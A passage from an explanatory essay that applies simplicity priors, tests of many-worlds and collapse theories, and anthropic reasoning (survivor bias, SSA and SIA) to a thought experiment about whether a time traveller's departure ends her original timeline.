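In *The Strong Occam's Razor* (2010), a forum writer known as cousin_it tries to show that most of us already reason this way. The example is a sealed box that will torture the person inside for fifty years and then destroy all the evidence, and that flies off too fast for anyone ever to catch it. Under a rival theory of physics, the victim vanishes as soon as the lid closes. This theory predicts the same observations as ordinary physics, yet we would still refuse to put anyone in the box. cousin_it suggests that we must therefore think the theory with the special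 exception is less likely, but concedes that the argument draws a factual conclusion from a moral reaction.

The example proves less than that. Someone who thought the two theories equally likely would refuse as well, since an even chance of fifty years of torture is a good enough reason. A better example is one where the extra law would make a harmless act terrible. People open doors without worrying that some hidden law will torture a stranger each time they do, and they would be reckless to do so if they gave such laws an even chance. (Yudkowsky admits that his rule can break down in theory for invented threats with enormous stakes, such as a demon who punishes a spoken word.)

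### A doorbell and a time machine

Suppose a stranger points at a doorbell and says that pressing it will end a populated world somewhere else. Known physics implies nothing of the kind, so the claim adds an unobservable law, and one that takes many bits to specify. The laws of physics are stated in terms of things like particles and fields, so a program with this extra law would have to spell out which arrangements of matter count as a pressed doorbell, what should then happen, and to which world. If this takes 100 bits, an illustrative figure that is probably too low, the prior is about one in 10<sup>30</sup>.

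The traveller's machine may look much the same before she leaves. If nothing in established physics lets anyone change the past, Ending and Continuing both need an extra law that allows it. Suppose this law makes each of them take 40 more bits to describe than Single History. Single History then starts out about a trillion times more probable than either. Remembering a fire that didn't happen is far too little evidence to overcome that, since it supplies fewer than seven bits if the chance of a false memory or a trick is one in a hundred, as assumed earlier. The original example gave much more weight to the idea that history can change, with priors of 0.2 for Ending and 0.5 for Continuing.

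But suppose she does get enough evidence to be confident that history has been altered. That evidence makes up for the initial improbability of the extra law under both hypotheses, since both need a rule for what happens when someone arrives in the past and a way to work out the new history from there. They differ only in what happens to the old history, and it is hard to say which of them makes an extra assumption about that.

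One can argue that the ordinary laws imply Continuing. They turn the world of 2040 into the world of 2041, and they include no rule that stops everything when only one person and one machine are missing. Seen this way, Ending resembles the vanishing photon, and Koshkin's view that history ends only for the traveller seems right. One of Yudkowsky's readers made a similar comparison in quantum mechanics. Some interpretations have a rule that removes all but one of the possible outcomes, while the many-worlds interpretation applies the equations without such a rule, so the extra worlds need no additional assumption.

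In the saved-state program in *Causal Universes*, by contrast, Continuing is the hypothesis that needs extra code. Loading an earlier copy overwrites the old 2040, so the program needs no separate instruction to destroy it. To keep both histories going, a programmer would have to add a list of histories and a loop that updates each of them in turn.

Several models make Ending true and several make Continuing true, so we should add up the weights on each side. The table does this for four of the models described earlier. The bit counts are invented and cover only what each model needs beyond the shared laws. In the second language, duplicating a running process is a basic instruction.

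| Model | Hypothesis | Extra bits, language 1 | Weight | Extra bits, language 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved state, overwritten | Ending | 10 | 4/4096 | 12 | 1/4096 |
| Growing block, cut back | Ending | 12 | 1/4096 | 12 | 1/4096 |
| Both histories run side by side | Continuing | 11 | 2/4096 | 9 | 8/4096 |
| Exterminous hypertime | Continuing | 12 | 1/4096 | 12 | 1/4096 |

In the first language the odds of Ending to Continuing are 5 to 3, so Ending has a probability of about 0.63 if these are the only models. In the second the odds are 2 to 9, which lowers the probability to about 0.18. A few bits either way are enough to change which model is more probable. The traveller's original odds of 2 to 5 correspond to a difference of only 1.3 bits, and a single typed character usually takes eight. Simplicity is therefore strong evidence against the doorbell claim but hardly helps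 to settle the time machine claim.

The two hypotheses are so close that small changes to the razor also matter. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought that memory might deserve some penalty after all, too small to affect most judgements but perhaps enough to tip a close one. That penalty would count against the hypothesis that the other world continues, because it needs memory for two histories.

Solomonoff's scheme also contains something that looks like a probability of the world ending. Some programs print a few digits and then stop, so the weights of "a zero comes next" and "a one comes next" can add up to less than the weight of the data so far. Neth mentions that we can read the shortfall as the probability that the sequence stops there. Sterkenburg is wary of reading it as the end of the universe, because if the method can encode anything as data, it could encode the end of the universe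 too. In any case, the traveller's friends could worry about such a stop whether or not anybody leaves, whereas Ending requires that it happen because she left.

### Predicting without choosing

A program gets weight in Solomonoff's sum by printing the traveller's observations. Two programs can print the same observations while computing different worlds. For example, one might stop computing the source timeline in 2040, while the other continues without ever printing the result. To predict what she will see next, we add both weights and don't need to know which program is correct. *This Territory Does Not Exist* uses this against Yudkowsky, pointing out that Solomonoff induction is explicitly a model for prediction and averages over many machines containing many different things, so it is an odd basis for claims about what exists.

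Hutter's version does distinguish between worlds. It splits a theory into one program that prints the whole universe and another that picks out what a particular observer sees, and adds their lengths. Ending and Continuing have different universe programs because only one of the universes contains a 2041 for the traveller's friends, even though the traveller sees the same things in both. Hutter recommends choosing the theory with the shorter total length, and regards length as an objective way to decide between theories that are "(so far) predictively indistinguishable".

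The words "so far" are important in that phrase. Hutter's case for simplicity is that simpler theories are more likely to make correct predictions. That is a good reason to bet on the shorter of two theories that may disagree tomorrow, but Ending and Continuing will never disagree about anything the traveller can see.

Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity helps much even with prediction. Solomonoff's method is guaranteed to learn eventually because it gives some positive weight to every hypothesis in a very large class, and it would still learn if the weights did not favour short programs. So the traveller's success as a forecaster would be no evidence that her priors for Ending and Continuing were right.

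One suggestion in the discussion around *The Strong Occam's Razor* gives another reason to think simpler theories more probable, which is that "A and B" can't be more probable than "A". "Odin created physics as we know it" includes all of "physics as we know it" and adds Odin, so it can't be more probable. This rule is a theorem and doesn't depend on what the theories predict. It doesn't help the traveller, because Ending and Continuing each add a claim about the old history to the claim that history has been altered, and neither contains the other.

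Another contributor distinguished two kinds of equivalence between theories. If we can prove that two theories give identical results in every possible situation, as with two formulations of classical mechanics, we have no reason to prefer either. If they merely agree on everything we have observed, they are different theories. A further reply added that theories which imply different unseen things can have different priors even if no evidence will ever distinguish them. So the fact that Ending and Continuing look the same to the traveller does not make them equally probable. She cannot use a good record of prediction to decide which deserves more weight, and some people doubt that such weights are probabilities at all.

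These doubts apply less to Yudkowsky's photon. We infer that it survives from equations that are probable because their predictions have been correct. The traveller has no equally well-tested equations for what happens to a history after someone leaves it.

### Which language?

Program length also depends on the language. Neth illustrates this with Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All the emeralds seen so far have been both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" is shorter than "all emeralds are grue" in a language with a basic word for green, but it can be longer in a language with a basic word for grue. Neth similarly contrasts "natural" machines, on which an endless row of zeros is simple, with "gruesome" ones, on which it is simpler for the zeros to turn into ones.

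Defenders of Solomonoff induction have two replies. The first is the invariance theorem. Any of these machines can imitate any other if we give it a translation program, so the lengths they assign to a hypothesis differ by no more than the length of the translator. But a translator might be 300 bits long, which would be much larger than the differences in the table. Sterkenburg adds that if we start with a particular sequence and then choose the machines, the difference between the lengths they assign to it "can be literally anything".

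The second reply is that people who start with different languages will come to make the same predictions as data accumulate. Neth questions whether this works in practice, because the approximations that a real computer could run don't always converge. Even perfect convergence wouldn't help the traveller, because it covers only predictions, and Ending and Continuing make the same ones.

The same trick seems to work for the doorbell. Somebody could design a language in which one short instruction means "end a world when anyone presses that doorbell", and in that language the stranger's claim is simple. The obvious defence is to fix the language before hearing the claim. A language designed without this doorbell in mind is very unlikely to have a short word for it, so the claim still takes a long description in practically every language we would think of using.

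This defence goes beyond the mathematics, which treats all universal machines alike. Sterkenburg observes that arguments for one preferred machine look suspiciously like arguments for particular assumptions about the world. We can accept that in the doorbell case, since hardly anyone would seriously propose the other assumption. But overwriting a state and duplicating a process are both ordinary operations, and fixing the language in advance doesn't settle which of them should have the shorter description.

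### Starting data and addresses

Several of Yudkowsky's readers objected that a program can't simulate anything from laws alone. It needs the positions of the quarks as well as the equations for them. *Belief in the Implied Invisible* partly allows for this, accepting that extra quarks do count against a model that predicts well only when someone specifies the exact positions of all the quarks.

A hypothesis loses probability only for the details it specifies, so Continuing does not lose probability for every chance event in the source timeline after 2040. Suppose *k* coins are tossed there after the traveller leaves. A program that prints one particular set of results needs *k* more bits than the basic *n*, so its weight is 2<sup>−(n+k)</sup>. But Continuing is true whichever of the 2<sup>k</sup> possible sets of results occurs, so we add up their weights. The total is 2<sup>k</sup> × 2<sup>−(n+k)</sup>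 = 2<sup>−n</sup>, the same as without the coin tosses.

A program also has to specify where in the universe the observer is. Hutter shows why with a string made by writing out the binary numbers in order: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A very short program can print this string, which contains every finite string somewhere, including a complete digital film of our universe. The program is useless as a theory, because the instructions for finding the film would be as long as the film. Hutter therefore adds the length of the instructions for locating the observer to the length of a theory.

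In an ordinary universe, the address that locates one person is short. Hutter estimates that it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all stars that have ever existed, 3 to pick out the Earth from the eight planets, and 33 to pick out one person from seven billion.

Addresses could affect the traveller's odds more than any difference in the laws. If Continuing is true, people go on being born in the source timeline after 2040, so more people exist. Suppose we identify the traveller by her number on a list of everyone who ever lives. If Continuing makes the list twice as long, her number takes one more bit, which halves the weight of Continuing. If it makes the list a thousand times longer, her number takes about ten more bits, which would outweigh every difference in the table. But we could also describe her as the person who stepped out of a time machine in 2020. That description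 is equally short under both hypotheses, so the extra people would not change the odds.

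## Can any evidence bear on the claim indirectly?

The missing fire was equally likely under Ending and Continuing, so it did not change the odds between them. But each hypothesis covers several models of time travel that rely on different laws of physics, and physicists can test some of these laws without a time machine.

The parallel-universe model is the clearest example, because it depends on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. After the missing fire, the traveller's odds of Ending to Continuing were 2 to 5. Suppose that parallel universes supply 60 per cent of her probability for Continuing and none of her probability for Ending. An experiment then gives a result that would be impossible if many worlds existed and is equally likely on every other model. Continuing keeps only 40 per cent of its weight, so the 5 becomes a 2 and the odds are even. The result has changed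 how likely she should think it is that the friends she left in 2040 still exist. The earlier conclusion that fifty years of shared observation cannot narrow a disagreement therefore holds only if Ending and Continuing make the same predictions about physics.

### Signals between branches

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a *superposition*, a combination of states that would exclude each other in everyday life. According to the many-worlds interpretation, measuring such a particle produces every possible result, each in its own branch of reality with its own copy of the experimenter. The standard equations are linear, so each part of a superposition develops as if the others were absent, and branches have no effect on one another once they have separated.

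In 1991 the physicist Joseph Polchinski showed that certain nonlinear equations would let people in different branches communicate. He called this an "Everett phone", after Hugh Everett, who originated the many-worlds interpretation. Kaplan and Rajendran (2021), in *A Causal Framework for Non-Linear Quantum Mechanics*, developed a nonlinear theory in which no influence travels faster than light. Normally a charged particle responds to the electromagnetic field A in its own branch. In their theory it responds to

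A + ε⟨A⟩

where ⟨A⟩ is the average field over all branches, weighted by their quantum probabilities, and ε is an unknown constant. If ε is zero, this is ordinary quantum mechanics. If it isn't, a voltage in one branch produces a faint voltage in the others, even after they have separated.

Polkovnikov, Gramolin and colleagues (2022) looked for that faint voltage in *Experimental limit on non-linear state-dependent terms in quantum theory*. They prepared a quantum bit with equal chances of reading 0 or 1, measured it, and used the result to control a switch that sent 3 volts to a voltmeter for a 1 and nothing for a 0. If many-worlds is right, every 0 comes with another branch where the 3 volts are on. The average over the two branches is 1.5 volts, so the meter in the 0 branch should show an extra 1.5 × ε volts.

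The team shuffled together 30,000 bits from an IBM quantum processor, 10,717 from an atomic nucleus in a diamond, and 60,000 from ordinary random-number software. The software bits served as a control because they do not split the world, so any voltage after a software 0 had to be ordinary leakage. The average reading after a 0 was −0.307 ± 0.020 billionths of a volt for the software bits and −0.316 ± 0.029 for the IBM bits, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either average. The team concluded, with 90 per cent confidence, that the size of ε is below 4.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. At that limit, 3 volts in one branch would add about 0.07 billionths of a volt in the other.

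Two other experiments have set tighter limits. Broz, You and colleagues (2022), in *Test of Causal Non-Linear Quantum Mechanics by Ramsey Interferometry*, put the vibration of a single calcium ion into a superposition and checked whether the ion's electric charge in one part affected the other. Their limit was 5.4 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. Earlier precision measurements of hydrogen had limited the effect only to about one part in a hundred, because it becomes very weak when an atom's position is spread out. The ion experiment works only while the two parts can still interfere, so it does not compare separate worlds.

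Melnychuk, Giaccone and colleagues (2024), in *An Improved Bound on Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, again looked for signals between separate branches, using a powerful radio source and a receiver cooled to 1.9 kelvin. They needed only 66 bits to reach a limit of 1.15 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. Nobody on the team was allowed to see individual bits, because an experimenter who reacted to them might have acted differently in the two branches. The source in one branch would then no longer have been on while the receiver in the other was measuring.

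The absence of a signal has several possible explanations. ε may be zero. There may be no other branches, since a measurement that leaves only one result also removes the effect. Or the branches containing our laboratories may carry too little of the total weight for the effect to be detected. Kaplan and Rajendran point out that ⟨A⟩ is an average over everything, including branches in which the Earth never formed. In conventional inflationary cosmology, galaxies grew from quantum fluctuations, so the Earth's location is probably empty space in most branches. If only a millionth of the total weight contained the laboratory, the signal and the limit on ε would both be a million times weaker. Polkovnikov and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the universe developed mostly in a classical way.

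The theory behind these tests is also disputed. *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025) argues that it fails a consistency condition on relativistic theories. Nonlinear laws also need not allow communication between branches. According to *A Causal Schrödinger-Newton Theory that Conserves Energy and Momentum* (2026), the physicist Adrian Kent has proposed a kind of nonlinear theory that rules it out. Failing to find a working Everett phone is therefore weak evidence against other branches, even though finding one would have been excellent evidence for them.

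An older gravity experiment shows how a test can count against a combination of claims. In 1981, Page and Geilker used radioactive decay to decide which of two positions to put weights in beside a sensitive balance. According to semiclassical gravity, gravity responds to the average position of matter. If both outcomes occur in different branches, the average lies in between and the balance should not turn, but it did. As *Quantum Gravity in a Laboratory?* (2022) explains, this rules out semiclassical gravity if many-worlds is true, but may not if measurements have single outcomes. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) uses the single-outcome assumption to defend a model of the same general kind. Anyone convinced of semiclassical gravity would therefore have to conclude that the other branch does not exist.

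Even ordinary linear quantum mechanics might allow messages between branches under extreme conditions. *Quantum observers can communicate across multiverse branches* (Violaris, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which an operator has complete control over a sealed laboratory. A friend inside measures a quantum bit, goes into room 0 or room 1 depending on the result, and writes a message. The operator then runs everything in the laboratory backwards except the writing on the paper. The two versions of the friend now differ only in ways that the operator knows, so he can swap them without reading the messages. He then runs the laboratory forwards again, and each version of the friend remembers writing one message but finds the other version's message on the paper.

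Violaris argues that if the paper contained a new mathematical proof, that would be evidence that its author in the other branch was just as real. The traveller has no operator outside both timelines who could do this for her, but the example shows that whether something can be verified can depend on how much control somebody has.

### Looking for collapse

Objective-collapse theories change quantum mechanics so that superpositions of large objects quickly settle into one state by themselves. Theorists usually want this to happen within about a hundredth of a second, before a person could notice. The other branches would then disappear long before anyone could live in them. Evidence for collapse would therefore undermine the parallel-universe version of Continuing, but it wouldn't show that populated histories end when travellers leave.

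In the best-known versions of collapse theory, a random disturbance causes collapse and also jostles charged particles, which makes them give off faint radiation. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, searched for this radiation with an underground detector built to find dark matter. In data equivalent to watching 1.16 tonnes of liquid xenon for a year, they found no significant excess of X-rays.

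One of the theories tested, continuous spontaneous localization, has two unknown constants, a collapse rate λ and a length r. The predicted radiation depends on λ/r². In 1986, Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed λ = 10<sup>−16</sup> per second and r = 10<sup>−7</sup> metres, which makes λ/r² equal to 10<sup>−2</sup> per second per square metre. The new upper limit is 3.0 × 10<sup>−3</sup>, about 135 times stricter than the previous best, so the experiment excludes the original values for the first time.

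Another theory, Diósi-Penrose, links collapse to gravity. It smears each particle's mass over a length R<sub>0</sub>, and the radiation it predicts grows as 1/R<sub>0</sub>³. In *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) review a test some of them published in 2021. A natural choice for R<sub>0</sub> is the distance over which each nucleus in a germanium crystal is spread out, about 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> metres. With that value, their formula implies roughly 140,000 extra events in the detector. It recorded 576 events in about 62 days, and the team expected 506 from known background sources. They concluded that R<sub>0</sub> must be larger than 5.4 × 10<sup>−11</sup> metres, and the xenon experiment has since raised that lower limit to 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres.

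Curceanu and colleagues say that the 2021 result did not rule out the Diósi-Penrose theory, or gravity-related collapse in general, although people discussing it sometimes said it had. Penrose proposed how long a superposition should last but not how it collapses, so his idea alone predicts no radiation. The limits also assume that the random disturbance is equally strong at all relevant frequencies. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) describes a collapse theory with no random disturbance, so the radiation experiments cannot test it.

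Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, argues much more strongly for other branches. He argues that no rival to standard quantum mechanics reproduces more than a small part of its successful predictions, and that the only consistent way to understand the standard theory is to accept the branches. If he is right, the branches are an implied invisible, like the photon that has flown out of reach. He acknowledges that hidden-variable theories, which add facts to the quantum state, usually aim to make exactly the same predictions as the standard theory. Radiation tests therefore cannot count against those theories.

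We can estimate how the lack of radiation changes the traveller's odds. Suppose the experiments had a one in ten chance of detecting collapse under every model except parallel universes, where they had no chance. The likelihood of finding nothing is then 0.9 under Ending and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 under Continuing, because parallel universes make up 60 per cent of that hypothesis. Her odds of Ending to Continuing move from 2:5 to 3:8, which lowers the probability of Ending from about 29 to 27 per cent. A detection would have raised it to 50 per cent.

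### Surviving someone else's departure

The traveller could get much better evidence by letting a colleague go first. If his machine vanishes and she is still there a minute later, then Ending is false for his departure. With her original priors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, this leaves Continuing at 5/8 and Single History at 3/8. If the laws treat all departures alike, Ending is false for hers too. The main doubt is whether the machine went to the past, since one that travelled to the future or disintegrated would also have vanished without ending anything.

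Nobody could ever observe the opposite result. If Ending has no exceptions, surviving even one departure still disproves it. The difficulty arises if departures end the source timeline only some of the time. Suppose she suspects that half of them do, and she has watched ten. She could reason that she had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten, so her suspicion is probably wrong. Or she could reason that she was bound to find herself in a surviving history whatever the risk, so her survival isn't evidence about how high the risk was.

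In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) reason in the second way about natural disasters. They argue that observers can only find themselves in places that have escaped destruction, so the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years may not show that planet-destroying events are rare. They say it does not even seem to rule out that a typical region of space is sterilized every 10,000 years and that we have been extremely lucky.

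### The broken collider

The same disagreement arose over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole or something else that would destroy the Earth. When it broke down in September 2008, soon after it was first switched on, many commenters suggested that we were alive only because it had failed. In *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked how many more failures it would take before this became a serious explanation.

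A reader, Z. M. Davis, assumed prior odds of one in a billion that the collider is deadly, and a one in five chance that a safe collider fails on each attempt. If the collider is deadly, anyone still alive to look is certain to see a failure. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds that the collider is deadly by five, and thirteen failures are enough to make a deadly collider more likely than not.

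Another commenter, simon2, replied that failures should not move us from our prior at all, because the chance of a technical fault does not depend on what the collisions would have done. He listed four possibilities, which the table shows with illustrative probabilities, assuming a one in ten chance that the collider is deadly and a one in five chance that it fails.

| | Collider fails | Collider works |
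|---|---|---|
| Deadly | 0.02 | 0.08 (nobody survives) |
| Safe | 0.18 | 0.72 |

The odds of deadly to safe start at 1 to 9. After a failure, only the left-hand column remains, and the odds are 0.02 to 0.18, which is still 1 to 9.

The table also shows where Davis's calculation differs. For someone who knows that the attempt is over and the world still exists, but hasn't heard how it went, the odds that the collider is dangerous are 0.02 to 0.90, or 1 to 45, because surviving is itself evidence that it is safe. If she then hears that the attempt failed, the odds rise by a factor of five, back to 1 to 9. Davis includes this rise but leaves out the earlier fall, which makes sense only if surviving is not evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom hold that view about natural disasters. Rules about one's own place in reality, such as SSA and SIA, are partly attempts to settle when survival counts as evidence.

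simon2's argument depends on failures being equally likely whether or not the collider is deadly. Some theories deny this kind of independence. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics describes a speculative proposal by Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya, on which influences from the future make it unlikely that a collider will ever produce many Higgs particles. On their theory, breakdowns are more likely than usual, so a series of them would be ordinary evidence for it.

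A contributor to a later discussion, *Seq Rerun How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many*, argued that enough failures could support the survival explanation once engineers had dealt with technical faults and sabotage. Such a series would suggest that the engineers' estimates were wrong. But if simon2 is right that survival also counts, it would not be evidence about whether the collider was deadly unless being deadly somehow made failures more likely. The collider was eventually repaired and ran for years. That result could only come from the bottom right of the table, and it is the only one of the three observable results from which we can learn much.

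### Looking for evidence that destruction would leave behind

Tegmark and Bostrom look for evidence that doesn't depend on our having survived, such as the fate of things whose destruction wouldn't have killed us. No other planet in the solar system has turned into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, so this kind of accident must be rare unless the destruction of one planet would have destroyed ours too.

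The second method deals with vacuum decay, in which empty space would drop to a lower energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or find its traces elsewhere. The method uses the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If a region of space has a constant risk of destruction, its chance of lasting a time *t* is e<sup>−t/τ</sup>, where τ is the average time until destruction. If τ is one billion years, a region is about 60 times more likely to last 5 billion years than 9.1 billion, so almost all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours.

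Tegmark and Bostrom use estimates of how many habitable planets formed at each date to calculate how surprising our late arrival would be for different values of τ. They conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years, so the yearly risk is below about one in a billion. Natural collisions at least as energetic as those in accelerators happen all the time. Tegmark and Bostrom cite an earlier safety report and assume that these collisions would trigger a disaster at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator would, which puts the yearly risk from accelerators below one in 10<sup>12</sup>.

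Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, argues that Earth's formation date is no evidence about how often most disasters happen. An asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists. A planet that formed early and one that formed late face the same risk over their first four billion years, so frequent asteroid impacts would not make observers more likely to live on early planets. This is a good objection to the general claim, but it is much weaker for vacuum decay, the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument, because vacuum decay would destroy a region whether or not its planets had formed yet.

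Kent also questions the figure for accelerators. On the most cautious assumptions, the safety report supports a factor of only ten, and nobody has shown that the chance of those assumptions being correct is close to one in 10<sup>12</sup>. An estimate that small is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Kent adds that even a risk of one in 10<sup>12</sup> may be unacceptable, because the disaster would kill six billion people and prevent all future generations.

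Survivors' bias can also distort the record of disasters that people might survive. The astronomer Milan Ćirković illustrated this in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) with a single catastrophe, such as an enormous volcanic eruption. Let P be the chance that it happens in some period, and Q the chance that observers like us exist afterwards if it does. If we would certainly exist without it, Bayes' rule gives

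P(catastrophe | we exist) = PQ / (PQ + 1 − P)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, the result is about 0.09, so only one in eleven groups of observers would find traces of a catastrophe in their past, even though the probability of a catastrophe was 0.5. Observers who estimated the danger from their own geological record would underestimate it by a factor of more than five. In a 2010 paper, Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this bias the *anthropic shadow*.

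The shadow's size is uncertain. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated from our species' 200,000 years of survival that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They thought survivors' bias was unlikely to change the estimate much. Anyone who accepts simon2's reasoning will also count our existence as evidence for a small P, which offsets some of the shadow.

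For Ending, Q is zero. However many timelines have stopped, nobody can have a record of their own timeline stopping. The traveller therefore cannot treat the absence of such records as evidence that departures are safe. She can use a record of departures that people watched and survived, though it is disputed whether survival counts as evidence when the danger is a matter of chance.

### When the test is the danger

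Departures are a test that might cause the disaster they are meant to investigate. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2020), the philosopher Preston Greene argues that experiments to find out whether we live in a computer simulation carry the same risk. Physicists have suggested, for example, looking in cosmic rays for signs that space has an underlying grid. Greene worries that if simulators are running our world for research, they might shut it down once we discovered it was a simulation. Researchers likewise stop a drug trial if patients discover who is getting the placebo, because the trial has lost its value.

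David Braddon-Mitchell and Andrew Latham reply in *Ancestor Simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes* that simulators may be just as interested in worlds whose inhabitants know about simulations. They also doubt that discovering that we are simulated would change ordinary life much. Even if it did, people in an unsimulated world could run the same experiments and wrongly conclude that they were simulated, so researchers might want to study how people react. They consider the probability of a disaster negligible and think we may go ahead with the experiments.

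A record of harmless experiments would do little to settle whether the claim is true. If simulators shut a world down as soon as its inhabitants got a positive result, the surviving worlds would contain only negative results. A reader of Yudkowsky's collider post similarly asked whether a collider might give physicists biased data by running normally except for the collisions that destroy the world.

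None of these works considers a small trial run of a time machine, but we can work out what one would show. Suppose the traveller and her team plan to send a grain of sand back by one second. If Continuing is true, the people who send the grain will still be there afterwards, and other people, in the altered history, will see a grain appear. If Ending is true, only the people who see it appear will exist. So if she presses the button to send the grain and nothing else happens, either Ending is false or the grain did not change the past. If a grain appears and she then decides not to send one, she has evidence that history can be altered, but she doesn't know whether the people who sent it are still alive.

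Only somebody who counts near copies as survivors would think the trial does little harm. Even if a grain appears, the team may disagree about what it implies. If Ending is true, everyone who lives past the trial sees a grain, while if Continuing is true, only some people do. Whether that difference favours Ending depends on how the traveller should count the people she might have been.

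## How does uncertainty about one's own place change the odds?

Suppose the traveller's team has ten members and goes ahead with the grain-of-sand trial. If Ending is true, ten people live past the trial and all of them see a grain. If Continuing is true, twenty people live past it and ten of them see a grain. When a grain appears in front of the traveller, she could reason that she was certain to see one if Ending is true but had only an even chance if Continuing is true, so the odds of Ending have doubled. Or she could reason that ten people see a grain either way, so the odds have not changed.

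Philosophers have named the rule behind each line of thought. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), she reasons as if she were a random pick from the observers in her *reference class* who exist in the actual world. Her reference class is the set of observers she counts herself among, such as all human beings. SSA is only a rule for deciding how likely you are to be a certain kind of person if the world is a certain way. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, stresses that it doesn't require believing in a real lottery, or in a time-travelling stork that drops babies at random points in history.

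Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), she does the same, but first weights each possible world by how many observers from the reference class it contains.

*Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell, 2022) presents both rules as procedures in which you multiply the prior of each possible world by a factor, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. For SSA, the factor is the share of that world's observers whose situation fits all your evidence. SIA multiplies this share by the world's total number of observers, so its factor is the number of observers whose situation fits. In the grain example, the SSA factors are 10/10 for Ending and 10/20 for Continuing, which doubles the odds of Ending. The SIA factors are both 10, so the odds don't change.

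### The calculation for a full departure

None of these philosophers applies the rules to Ending and Continuing, but we can, using invented numbers. Let a unit be ten billion people. One unit is born in the source timeline before the traveller leaves. If Continuing is true, nine more are born there afterwards. The new timeline has ten units in either case. The traveller has ruled out Single History and gives Ending and Continuing a prior of one half each.

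If Ending is true, the total is 1 + 10 = 11 units. If Continuing is true, it is 1 + 9 + 10 = 20.

Start with SSA and put everyone in the reference class. Exactly one person fits the traveller's evidence, since only she stepped out of that machine. With *u* people in a unit, her share is 1/(11*u*) under Ending and 1/(20*u*) under Continuing. The *u* cancels, which leaves

P(Ending) = (1/2 × 1/11) / (1/2 × 1/11 + 1/2 × 1/20) = (1/22) / (1/22 + 1/40) = 20/31

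or about 0.65. Now put only travellers in the class. There is one traveller under each hypothesis, so her share is 1 both times:

P(Ending) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2

SIA gives the same answer with either class. With everyone included, the weights of 11 and 20 cancel the shares:

P(Ending) = (1/2 × 11 × 1/11) / (1/2 × 11 × 1/11 + 1/2 × 20 × 1/20) = 1/2

With only travellers included, the weights and the shares are all 1, and the result is again 1/2.

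Finally, take someone who lives in the source timeline before the departure and knows that it is coming. Suppose he uses SSA and counts only the source timeline's people. If Ending is true, all of them are born before the departure. If Continuing is true, only one in ten is. So

P(Ending) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/10) = (1/2) / (11/20) = 10/11

or about 0.91. The table adds the shepherd who can't tell which timeline he is in, now in 2045. If Ending is true, there is one such shepherd. If Continuing is true, there are two.

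| Who is reasoning | Rule and reference class | Factor for Ending | Factor for Continuing | P(Ending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | SSA, everyone | 1/11 | 1/20 | 20/31 (0.65) |
| Traveller | SSA, travellers only | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Traveller | SIA, either class | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Person in the source before the departure | SSA, source only | 1 | 1/10 | 10/11 (0.91) |
| Person in the source before the departure | SIA | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
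| Shepherd in 2045 | SSA, everyone | 1/11 | 2/20 | 10/21 (0.48) |
| Shepherd in 2045 | SIA | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |

The priors of one half keep the arithmetic simple. If the traveller instead starts from her earlier odds of 2 to 5, SSA with everyone in the reference class multiplies them by 20/11, giving 8 to 11. Her probability for Ending rises from 29 to 42 per cent, although she has observed nothing new about the source timeline.

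### Who belongs in the reference class?

The traveller's answer under SSA depends on whom she counts in her reference class, which SSA doesn't specify. Isaacs and colleagues ask whether the class should include pangolins, ants, ant colonies and supercomputers, or even separate stretches of one person's life.

There is a good argument against very narrow reference classes. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, points out that in a large enough universe every possible observation happens somewhere, because a black hole has a minute chance of emitting a brain in any given state. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin. If it were 3.1 kelvin, some deluded observers would still seem to measure 2.7. We reject 3.1 because only a tiny share of observers would see what we see. This reasoning works only if the class includes people who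 see other things. If it contained only people with exactly our evidence, our share would be 100 per cent on both theories, and we could not use any measurement to tell them apart.

The class of travellers has a similar defect. It has one member, so her share is 1 whatever happens to everyone else.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question. In their example, Alice was born in Wales and has no idea whether Wales or the USA has more people. They multiply the chance that someone exactly like Alice exists by the chance of picking her from the class. If each Welsh person has the same tiny chance ε of being exactly like her, the result is

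N<sub>Wales</sub> × ε × 1 / (N<sub>Wales</sub> + N<sub>USA</sub>)

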